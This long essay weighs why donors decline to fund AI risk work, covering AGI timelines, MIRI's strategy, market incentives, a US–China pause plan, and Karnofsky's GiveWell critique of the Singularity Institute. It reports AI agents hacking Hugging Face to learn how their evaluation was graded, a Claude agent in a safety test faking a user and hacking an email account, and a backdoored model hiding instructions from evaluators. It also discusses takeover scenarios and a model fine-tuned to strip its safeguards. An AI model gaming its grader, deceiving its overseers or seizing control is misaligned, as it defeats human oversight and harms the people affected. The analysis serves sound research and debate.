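The experts also gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, assuming it arrives this century. They put the chance of its arriving this century at 80%, which implies roughly a 20% chance of AGI within 13 years. They gave the same chance to its not arriving this century, which is what the retired engineer expects.

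The panel answered before much of the news about AI progress came out. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. In November METR, an independent evaluation organisation, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was doing more of the research.

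Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* because of METR's report. They all now think an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given a speed-up this large by November less than a 4% chance. Their mistake is relevant to Hanson's argument because even people who forecast AI full-time did not foresee this acceleration.

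The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change of mind on 13 November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics did much to persuade him. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in October 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel concedes Ord's point that AI has shown little ability to ask powerful questions or open new areas of mathematics. He thinks this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know whether a training recipe works.

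The most alarming forecast of the month came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover: AI systems make the decisions that matter on Earth, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one trying to stop the US military. He puts the risk of a takeover next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also gives a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The two estimates are compatible because a system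 could have the power to take over without using it.

Others expect a longer wait. Ord told Wiblin in July that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. Despite this difference, they agreed that either number was high enough to require a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty.

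### Did support grow as the dates moved closer?

If people declined because they thought the danger was far off, support should have risen as forecasts shortened. Ord reports that the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. The field grew quickly over roughly the same period. If 80,000 Hours' estimate of "a few thousand" people in 2025 means 3,000, the workforce had more than doubled every year since 2022. Coefficient Giving's commitments also rose steeply, and prominent people gave their public support, most visibly in the 2023 statement on extinction.

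Funding matches forecasts much less closely from year to year. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that individual forecasters' dates moved closer in 2023 and 2024, further away in 2025, and closer again in early 2026. In April 2026, for example, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. If funding depended only on forecasts, it should have slowed in 2025, but Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled that year. However, grants can lag behind the beliefs that prompt them, and the 2025 shift was small compared with the earlier one.

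Other things changed along with the dates. Researchers now had capable models to study, which made technical work easier and removed one of Hanson's reasons for waiting. They also had examples of bad behaviour. Christiano described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, invented a fake user to argue for accepting it, and hacked the email of the person maintaining the software. A donor who read about that might revise their view of how severe the danger is without changing their timeline. The organisations also had longer records to judge. We would expect this growth if doubts about urgency had held many people back, but better evidence about any of the other judgements would also have produced growth.

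### When the danger seems too close

A short timeline can also be a reason to refuse. A doctoral student who begins this autumn might finish in 2031, four years after Lifland and colleagues expect AI to take over AI research. A donor who shares their forecast could reasonably decline to pay for the degree, even though that donor would be more worried about AI than almost anyone. Ord's list of projects that take years to produce results includes founding a field, writing a book, foundational research and rising through the ranks of government.

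People with the shortest timelines are changing which kind of work they prefer. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers, and want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Christiano wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. A pause would also make slower research worth funding again, so a donor who expects AGI in two years might support advocacy for a pause first, and a ten-year research programme only if the advocacy succeeds.

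In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and equally bad if it fails when the crucial events come later. Ord suspects that professionals in the field may already be betting on AGI arriving early, rather than just hedging against it. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close, but he had time to write it, and people had time to read it and change their careers.

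## Do people decline because they think the problem cannot be solved, or will solve itself?

The civil servant expects dangerous AI within a decade, but he refuses to fund the work because he thinks extra effort would achieve almost nothing. People reach that conclusion for very different reasons. Some think nobody can make advanced AI safe in time, while others think companies will do it without help from charities. Some think the useful work cannot start yet, and a few think safety research increases the danger.

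In a simple model, an optimist and a pessimist can both decline to support AI risk work because they expect it to change the outcome very little. Let p be the probability that advanced AI goes well, and suppose that each extra $1 million of work multiplies the odds, p ÷ (1 − p), by the same factor, slightly above 1. The gain in p is then proportional to p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is either 1% or 99%. Someone nearly certain of disaster and someone nearly certain of success would therefore both value the work at about a twenty-fifth of what an undecided person would. If news that alignment is harder than expected lowers the optimist's estimate from 99% to 90%, the optimist will value the work nine times as much, while the same news will make the pessimist value it even less. A person who thinks the work is premature expects the factor to be larger in later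 years, and one who thinks it backfires puts the factor below 1.

### Too hard to solve in time

MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, sets out the pessimistic case in *The Problem*. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting a vast set of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing goals into it. Nobody can read the resulting goals from the numbers. The system may therefore end up pursuing something that happened to accompany high scores during training, much as evolution left people craving sugar instead of wanting as many descendants as possible.

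Engineers usually deal with such faults by trial and error. MIRI replies that many of the important faults won't appear until a system is powerful enough to be lethal, so developers must solve them on the "first critical try". Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

By the model above, 90% would not be a reason to abandon research, because with p at 10% the work is still worth more than a third of what it would be at 50%. MIRI turned away from research because it stopped believing that research was changing the odds, and much of its evidence came from its own record.

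The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* gives the institute's history. Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence meant greater morality. He decided that assumption was wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on the theory of how an ideal agent should reason, and from 2017 on a programme with more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote that the later programme had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

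In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. It still thought policy work very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan it knew of looked worse. It wants an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Failing that, it wants governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project. The public had been more receptive than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and Senator Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking those present for their probability of doom.

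Lisa Thiergart, also at MIRI, disagreed. She argued in a footnote to the update that research was still what the institute did best, and that technical evidence aimed at regulators and company decision-makers would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A commenter questioned how much past failure shows, since perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. The commenter added that physicists had spent decades searching for the ether before Einstein dropped the concept. This is a good reason to doubt that the problem is insoluble, but MIRI accepts that safe designs may exist in principle and claims only that nobody will find one soon enough. The possibility of a sudden breakthrough at an unknown date only partly answers that claim.

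Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a wide audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare aligning a superintelligence to three kinds of engineering that leave little room for error. A space probe's faults may show up only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A nuclear reactor can go out of control faster than its operators can react. A secure computer has to withstand an intelligent attacker who looks for cases its designers missed.

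Jakub Kraus reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). The questions are how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would win a conflict with humans, and what will happen before anyone builds one. On the first, Kraus points out that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, test the results and make changes. He adds that AI systems might do much of the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system able to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good solutions from bad ones. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a period in which AI is capable enough to help and still safe enough to use.

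Whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity depends partly on the defences it faces. In the book's story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, breaks into biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus notes that better security at AI companies and laboratories would make each step harder, and that cheap language models could monitor a system like Sable for signs of malice.

He also finds the humans in the story too passive. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet its makers do no real safety testing, and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. In a real incident in July 2026, a thousand of OpenAI's internal agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to learn how their evaluation was graded. *Was the HuggingFace hacking incident scheming?* (Krakovna, 2026) reports that they coordinated on an improvised message board. Unlike the agencies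 in the story, people knew that AI agents were responsible. That supports this part of Kraus's criticism, though OpenAI's precautions had not prevented the attack.

The deepest disagreement is about whether experience with weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on that experience to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth. Kraus thinks their argument is convincing only if AI ability jumps sharply, and that otherwise developers could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. A gradual rise would help, because the last system that couldn't take over would closely resemble the first that could. It would help much less if the earlier system behaved well only because it knew it couldn't yet take over.

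Kraus wrote his review to dispute the certainty of doom, but it also weakens the case for giving up. Donors can pay for all the measures that could have stopped Sable, such as monitoring, computer security and the screening of laboratories.

### Solved anyway

The optimist's best evidence is that companies already make their products safer to protect their sales. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) calls this market-supplied safety, though Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, is not himself optimistic about the market. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot named Tay, which quickly learned from users to repeat racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. That failure helped push OpenAI and Anthropic to develop methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the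 answers people prefer. Customers want a model that does as they ask, so the companies would have paid for much of this work even without any concern about extinction.

Nielsen thinks markets supply safety well when customers suffer the harm quickly and can see where it came from. Markets do badly when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with air pollution. An AI takeover would harm everyone, and it might come after years of excellent service. An aircraft maker also survives a crash and can correct the design, but people might not get that chance after a takeover.

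Jeff Kaufman, a programmer in the effective altruism movement, wondered in 2017 whether companies' desire for AI that does what they want would solve the problem. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, gave him a related answer. He said research on safety and transparency has short-term benefits but larger long-term ones, so companies will tend to invest too little in it. This persuaded Kaufman that he had been asking the wrong question.

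In a July 2026 interview, Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours put a newer version of the optimistic view to Daniel Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). She said OpenAI would learn from the Hugging Face incident and make a repeat much less likely, and asked why developers couldn't keep fixing failures as they appeared. Kokotajlo's main answer was that some failures stay hidden, because a system that understands its situation and has the wrong goals may conceal those goals until it no longer needs to. He also expects developers to have to stop and redo training several times on the way to superintelligence, and thinks the delays will add up to much more than a few months. Safe training may also take longer than training without safety measures.

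Some laboratory evidence suggests that concealment is possible. Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" paper of January 2024, which MIRI cites, trained a model to follow secret instructions. The model kept them secret during evaluations and reasoned, though incompetently, about when to lie to its evaluators. The researchers had planted the instructions, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such behaviour arises by itself.

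Optimists often say that warnings have been common and nothing terrible has happened. Years of good behaviour are evidence against the view that every model is about to revolt. But they give little evidence of whether a system has good goals or is waiting for a chance to act on bad ones, since it would behave well in either case. A donor who trusts companies to fix the faults customers notice could still fund work on faults that customers never see.

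### Too early to work on

Kaufman questioned Amodei as part of a project to decide whether AI risk deserved high priority. He spent most of July 2017 on it and wrote up the result that September in *Superintelligence Risk Project*. He thanked 15 people by name, including Amodei, Paul Christiano, Owen Cotton-Barratt, the safety researchers Krakovna and Jacob Steinhardt, Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy, and Michael Littman, a computer science professor at Brown University. He also thanked several people who had spoken to him anonymously. One person discussed the notes of their conversation with him at length, then decided not to let him publish them.

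In his *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017), Kaufman sorted what he had heard into three camps.

| View of AGI | What to do in 2017 | Who held the view |
|---|---|---|
| It is too far away for anyone to know what it will be like | Nothing yet; making current systems safer is good research but doesn't reduce the risk from superintelligence | Most machine learning researchers, he thought, and many practitioners |
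| It may come soon from similar systems, or lessons from current systems will carry over | Make current systems better aligned, more transparent and more robust | Many AGI researchers, fewer others in machine learning |
| It will be safe only if we first understand intelligence and decision-making | Build a theory of provably aligned AGI | MIRI and a fair number of effective altruists |

One of the three questions the camps disagreed about most was whether AGI would resemble the systems of 2017. The more similar they were, the more of the safety work of that time would carry over. Kaufman thought this was the main disagreement between those who wanted to wait and those who wanted to improve existing systems.

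Another question was whether theory can advance without constant testing on real systems. Most machine learning researchers doubted it. Littman worried that people concerned about AI risk were making deductions that were consistent with each other but had not been checked against the world. He argued that since we can't tell whether such work is progress, it probably isn't. The remaining question was whether safety requires proof. MIRI's supporters thought it did, so they had little faith in methods that only let us observe a system behaving well.

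Kaufman also suspected that effective altruists were more comfortable than others with work that would probably turn out to be useless. Some would accept a 15% chance that a problem was the right one to study, because solving it would matter so much if it was. This difference is more about attitudes to risk than about AI.

He ended up undecided about whether AI risk should be a high priority. Highly qualified researchers held views that others considered absurd, and he thought he would need to know much more about machine learning to judge between them. He did believe that AGI was still far away, both in time and in the technical work required. Early safety research might lay foundations, but he leaned towards thinking it mattered more that later researchers would have better tools and be less likely to study the wrong thing.

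He thought early work was valuable mainly for building a field. If safety became urgent, it would help to have trained researchers and a culture of doing the work well. He had also met so much hostility to MIRI among machine learning researchers that he feared they might come to regard safety as something their profession didn't do. He therefore wanted the field to grow slowly and steadily, and to draw in the people best suited to the work.

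Events have largely answered the question about resemblance. Kaufman's example of practical safety work in 2017 was getting a system to learn its goal from people instead of from a programmer's formula. RLHF does this, and Nielsen describes it as one of the techniques that make today's commercial models do what customers want. People who said in 2017 that nobody could do useful work yet were wrong about the systems of 2026. If the forecasters who expect AI to take over AI research within a few years are right, those systems are the direct predecessors of AGI.

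The other two disputes remain open. MIRI's disappointment with its research is weak evidence against theory, because the programme that Soares said had largely failed was the engineering-heavy one. Companies release models after observing their behaviour, without proof of safety, and MIRI's supporters thought observation wasn't enough because failures could stay hidden. Kaufman was probably right that research would get easier. But his preference for slow growth depended on having a lot of time, and anyone who shares his reasoning today would have to replace that assumption. People who still say it is too early mainly make a narrower claim, that the systems worth worrying about will differ so much from current ones that present methods won't carry over. MIRI believes something similar and concludes that governments should stop development.

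### Work that makes things worse

The success of RLHF can also count against alignment research. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that researchers who make AI controllable also make it more useful and more profitable, and so bring dangerous abilities closer. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

Nielsen's argument starts from the power that AI would give people, whether or not it ever escapes their control. A deep understanding of nature can be used for good or harm, as when quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine but also helped to produce nuclear weapons. Superintelligent AI would speed up discovery, and Nielsen fears that it would uncover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity. An engineered virus might be one. A well-aligned model would refuse to help design it, but he expects armies, companies and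 open-source groups to build models without such limits. Limits can also be removed from existing models. A team led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

Nielsen accepts that alignment work makes AI less likely to go rogue, but he objects that it also speeds up the arrival of everything else, while defences depend on laws and institutions that change slowly. He compares an aligned AI to a safe match. Societies dealt with fire by changing building materials, writing fire codes and installing alarms, not by making matches harmless. By 2014 the United States was spending over $300 billion a year on fire safety.

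The objection that AI risk work does harm is about tractability, because a competent team would do at least as much harm as a mediocre one. However, Karnofsky's complaint in 2012 that the Singularity Institute's approach raised the risk was about one organisation's plans.

On the forum LessWrong, one reader of Nielsen's essay suggested aligning AI to a principle such as not developing technologies that human institutions can't keep up with, since scientists have often foreseen dangers early. This doesn't deal with people who would build a model without the principle. Another reader argued that the defences Nielsen prefers only delay the danger, while an aligned superintelligence could offer lasting protection. A third said that America and China were already racing, and that alignment research was the only organised effort to make the result friendly to humans. This reply is stronger than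 the first. If companies will reach superintelligence anyway, the choice is between an aligned one and an unaligned one, and a slight delay may not be worth a higher chance of takeover.

How much harm a donor does also depends on what would happen without the donation. Nielsen believes that nearly all of the alignment work at the leading companies serves their business goals. If so, they would pay for it themselves, and a charity that paid for more would do little good or harm. His argument therefore applies most strongly to commercially valuable research that companies wouldn't otherwise have done. It hardly applies to a test for dangerous abilities that might delay a product. Nielsen wants more work on defences, such as ways to screen orders for synthetic DNA without revealing customers' secrets.

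### Tractable by what means?

Nielsen would refuse to fund one kind of AI risk work but would fund another. MIRI separates the approaches even more clearly. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports growing pessimism that anyone will solve alignment in time, but growing hope for an agreement between governments to stop frontier development for a very long time. A donor who asks only whether the problem is tractable would miss this difference.

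In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a detailed proposal for such an agreement. *AI 2040* presents its scenario, "Plan A", as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Both countries ban the rapid acceleration that would follow if AI took over AI research. Companies publish how they train their models, which lets outsiders check their work and rivals catch up, so no single company or government ends up with all the power.

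A slowdown could also backfire. Computing power would keep growing during the pause, so if the deal collapsed, the race would resume with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much. The plan therefore requires the parties to destroy the data centres built since the deal began if the deal collapses.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors think the two governments could check on each other. About 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. The initial monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new centre.

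Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers working alone could solve alignment even in a decade. He thinks they could probably do it within the plan if they first produced trustworthy AI researchers at about human level and then put a billion of them to work. Asked for his overall view, he said people will not solve these problems in time. He thinks alignment is close to hopeless unless development slows, which would make it tractable.

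Plan A gives a 5% to 20% chance that governments will adopt it or something like it, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even then. A donor deciding whether those odds are a reason to refuse needs to know how far money could shift them. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on us. If we take that as a 50% risk, adopting the plan would cut it by 35 percentage points. The imaginary donors wanted each $1 million to cut the risk by at least 1 in 10 million. A $100 million campaign would meet that bar if it raised the chance of adoption by about 0.003 percentage points. Nobody knows whether a campaign could do that, or whether a clumsy one would lower the chance.

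Critics of Plan A mostly object to its politics. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists the most common objections, among them that America would never agree, that China would never agree, and that the market can handle alignment. A reader of the announcement added that politicians would first have to accept the idea of a race to superintelligence, and might then take over the AI companies. Kokotajlo points to the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union coordinated constantly even though Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project. But those countries were already at war with a common enemy, and the American and Chinese governments would have to see AI as one too. In Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo defends recommending what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

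To justify refusing everyone, the civil servant must therefore defend both his belief that no safety method will be ready in time and his belief that no treaty will hold. If cheap monitoring equipment persuaded him that a treaty could hold, he would have a reason to pay for the equipment even if he still thought alignment research was hopeless at the present pace.

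## What did GiveWell's refusal to fund the Singularity Institute turn on?

Even a donor who thinks the danger is close and reducible has to find an organisation worth funding. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, spent years explaining in public why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, which was renamed MIRI in 2013. GiveWell mostly recommended charities with proven and cost-effective programmes. Karnofsky later ran Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. He published his reasons for refusing and, later, for changing his mind, so we can check which judgements he revised.

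### A large risk and a weak opportunity

Karnofsky first answered readers' questions about the institute in a short blog post, GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He thought AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off, but he did not think donating to the institute was a strong way to do good. He then knew the subject only from two blogs and from talking to the institute's president, Michael Vassar.

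In the comments, Karnofsky said he would value a project that cut the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1%, but he had heard many proposals and none seemed likely to have a real effect. He was also bothered that the case for such charities would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the project or its staff. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the MIRI grant for Open Philanthropy six years later, compared the work to voting in a swing state, where one vote has perhaps a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election. Karnofsky replied that he had no objection to small probabilities if he could trust the figures, but here he had none to trust, and he thought giving would be like paying Pascal's mugger.

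In May 2011 Karnofsky put his doubts to Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute and one of the programmers who built Skype. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the call, with about six weeks of emails, as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*. Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster at a double-digit percentage, and compared the situation to a terminal illness, in which the patient tries whatever might work. Karnofsky thought the institute's research was like trying to design Facebook before the internet existed. Dario Amodei, also on the call, doubted that the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would apply to whatever people eventually built. When Tallinn compared the work to defusing a bomb, Karnofsky replied that none of them knew anything about bombs, and so they couldn't prepare useful advice for the bomb squad.

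The Facebook comparison expresses a doubt about tractability, of the kind held by people who think the work is premature, though it sounds like an objection about urgency. Tallinn asked how far off Karnofsky thought AGI was, and gave his own estimate of at least a 10% chance within two decades. Karnofsky said this didn't sound unreasonable and wasn't a key disagreement. By "far" he meant far in technology. Even if AGI came within 20 years, he expected people to build many narrower systems first. One that did philosophy better than any human, for example, could make all the institute's earlier work obsolete. A shorter forecast would not have removed this doubt, because the narrower systems would have come sooner too.

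He also saw few technical accomplishments from the staff, and asked Tallinn whether "this team, at this time" could build safety tools. If the institute had special insight into AI, he thought, it should be able to sell something useful along the way, such as speech recognition software, and this would test its abilities. Tallinn vouched for the staff's intelligence but rejected the test, arguing that a dying patient wants the cure and does not ask whether the research has commercial by-products.

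### The objections to the argument

Karnofsky (2012) posted a long critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong that May. The rest of GiveWell's staff agreed with his conclusion, though he asked readers to attribute the arguments only to him. As he understood it, the institute wanted to work out a theory of "Friendliness", a way to match an AGI's goals to human values, before anyone built an AGI.

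Karnofsky thought a Friendly AGI would still be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if the institute built one with a written proof that its goals were safe and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and qualified people check the proof. Cryptographers still find mistakes in proofs of security after decades of practice. A proof about an AGI could also be valid but use a bad definition of safety, or the system could have a false picture of the world. By the institute's own reasoning, any of these errors would probably be fatal, and nobody could test the theory before relying on it.

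He also accused the institute of ignoring the difference between tools and agents. Both kinds of program can calculate which action would best achieve a goal, given the data they have. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it and leaves the decision to the user. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and shows the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky believed that nearly all software worked like this and that AGI probably would too. People could then use a tool-AGI to help design a safe agent, testing as they went. He thought the institute's work would most likely have no effect, but that any effect it did have would be to increase the risk of extinction by encouraging people to build agents.

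Karnofsky's remaining objection was that the institute's scenario was too specific. The institute's theory would be useful only if AGI arrived in a jump, before narrower systems had transformed the world, and if making a system friendly was a separate task from making it intelligent. In ordinary programming, the two tasks often aren't separate. Apple's engineers, for example, could judge how intelligent Siri was only by how much it helped people. Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless.

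Karnofsky listed his doubts about timing separately, under "other objections". It wasn't clear to him that AGI was imminent enough to matter, or that other risks weren't closer. It also wasn't clear that an AGI would be as powerful as the institute believed (humans are far more intelligent than mosquitoes and still haven't got rid of them), or that it would attack people when it could bargain with them. If these had been his only objections, he wrote, he would have found the institute's case strong enough to justify investment. Urgency was therefore not the deciding issue, and convincing him that AGI was ten years away would not have removed his main objections.

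### The objections to the organisation

Karnofsky gave a lot of weight to the quality of the institute's people because it was attempting something new and, unlike a charity that distributes bed nets, could not point to earlier programmes that worked. He had read most of the institute's published work and found no clear answer to his objections. Since one of its main aims was to persuade people of the danger, he counted weak arguments as poor performance. The institute also had few impressive endorsements. Supporters mentioned the investor Peter Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, but Thiel seemed to want faster innovation and Kurzweil seemed to expect safety to come from transparency and strong institutions.

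The institute had few ways of finding out whether it was succeeding. Its measurable goals were things like designing a new website. Its staff seemed to believe that they were unusually rational, and their evidence was largely Yudkowsky's essays on rationality. Karnofsky enjoyed the essays but pointed out that someone can write well about basketball without being able to play. Most of the staff's time seemed to go on blogging and rationality training, with few publications on AI. In 2009 the institute also lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of that year's budget of $541,080.

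Karnofsky liked the staff's sincerity and thought the new leadership was an improvement. But he would have been extremely wary of giving to such an organisation even if he had fully accepted its mission and known of no other group pursuing it. He was also unlikely to think well of its work until it answered his objections or changed its position. His doubts about the organisation and his doubts about its argument were each enough for a refusal in 2012, so resolving only one set would not have changed the decision.

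| Reason in 2012 | Main judgement | What makes the assignment uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A Friendly AGI would still be dangerous | Tractability | Little: he thought even the best team would probably fail |
| The institute ignored tools | Actor competence | If AGI will be a tool anyway, the danger is also smaller, which is severity |
| The scenario was too specific | Tractability | If ordinary programming produces friendly AI, this is partly severity |
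| AGI might not be imminent | Urgency | Little |
| AGI might be weaker or less hostile | Severity | Little |
| The institute argued badly | Actor competence | Bad arguments are also a reason to doubt the conclusion |
| Few experts endorsed it | Actor competence | He also took it as a sign that experts had good counterarguments |
| No feedback, few publications, the theft | Actor competence | Little |

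### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, read a draft of the critique and largely accepted it, "especially re: past organizational competence". Karnofsky added this comment to the top of his post and counted it in the institute's favour. In a longer reply, Muehlhauser conceded that the institute's arguments were often vague, that it had hardly tried to get endorsements, and that its leaders had often been irrational about running an organisation. The institute had won judgments ordering two former employees to repay the stolen money, had recovered a few thousand dollars, and now had at least three people checking its accounts. He defended the blogging and events as a way to find donors and mathematicians, because until recently the institute had too few of either to start a research team. Nate Soares, who later succeeded him, wrote on the EA Forum that the old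 institute had made some obvious mistakes, and referred readers to Karnofsky's critique.

Yudkowsky replied that tools and agents would require the same specialists, because someone has to work out from a program's mathematics what it will do in the world. He argued that a tool could also be dangerous, for example if it proposed a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer and no human could check the claim. He did not think that most software waits for approval. A car's stability control acts without waiting for the driver, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. He added that eminent researchers had proposed many "obvious" solutions to AI risk, and that hardly any of them had suggested tools. If he was right about this, the institute's silence on the idea was weak evidence of incompetence.

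The AI systems companies have built since then support both sides. The first popular chatbots did little except answer questions, much as Karnofsky had expected. The training that made them useful also made them better behaved, which fits his point about Siri. But Tallinn had warned in 2011 that somebody could turn a question-answering system into an agent by connecting it to a trivial "master" program that acted on its answers. Karnofsky had replied that connecting Google Maps to a car was neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person. Companies have since found it easy and tempting to connect language models to software that acts on the models' decisions, and agents of this kind carried out the Hugging Face attack.

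Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky also said Karnofsky had taken too narrow a view of the institute's mission. They said it existed to employ experts on the whole problem of Friendly AGI and wasn't committed to one design. Karnofsky agreed that this weakened some of his criticisms, but he thought a broader mission required a more impressive organisation. Donors can check whether a group that promises a particular theory is producing it, and whether anyone else is doing it better, but when a group promises to do whatever reduces AI risk, donors have little to check and must rely on the quality of its people. Muehlhauser listed Yudkowsky's essays, his Harry Potter novel and the institute's annual conference as achievements. Karnofsky had enjoyed all of them but didn't think they were enough.

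The dispute was partly about what standard the institute had to meet to merit a donation. Muehlhauser compared it with other groups working on AI risk, whereas Karnofsky compared it with every charity that asks for donations.

Karnofsky suggested that donors who cared about existential risk but found only one weak group working on it put their money in a donor-advised fund and announce that it was for existential risk. Such a fund lets donors recommend grants to charities later. He expected withholding money this way to do more for the institute's mission than giving it, because the institute would have a reason to improve. Muehlhauser thought reforming the institute would be easier than starting a new one, which would have to build up its own donors, staff and experience.

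A reader asked Karnofsky what a good enough organisation would look like, and how likely one was to appear within five or ten years if donors saved their money instead. This is a serious difficulty for the advice to save, since the money does nothing until someone founds a better group. The advice also depends more on urgency than the rest of his case does, because a donor who expects dangerous AI within five years can't wait long for a better organisation.

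### What changed by 2016

Karnofsky still had doubts after the institute became MIRI and turned to mathematical research in 2013. That October he, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science, met its leaders. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), a transcript of the meeting, he begins by admitting that the three visitors often told each other they couldn't believe what MIRI was doing. He wanted to know whether MIRI should be planning to build its own Friendly AI or producing research for others, whether its technical problems were worth solving, and whether it was attracting the right people. Yudkowsky had little hope of handing safety results to a project that was about to destroy the world, because he thought the builders had to design for safety from the start. Steinhardt disagreed because he thought that with more safety research,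 developers could leave safety until later in the design.

*Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, 2016) explains how Karnofsky's views had changed, most importantly in how he interpreted the silence of experts. In 2012 he had assumed that a topic this important would have a community of experts, and that if they didn't endorse MIRI's arguments, they probably had good reasons. He guessed that one of those reasons was the difference between tools and agents. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and gathered that most of their colleagues had no particular reason for dismissing the risk, but were either uninterested or afraid of looking unserious.

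Karnofsky skimmed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) before it came out, and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, but more clearly and carefully. He would have confidently predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead it received much praise, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem". The criticisms Karnofsky read seemed weak, and none from AI researchers used his argument about tools. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

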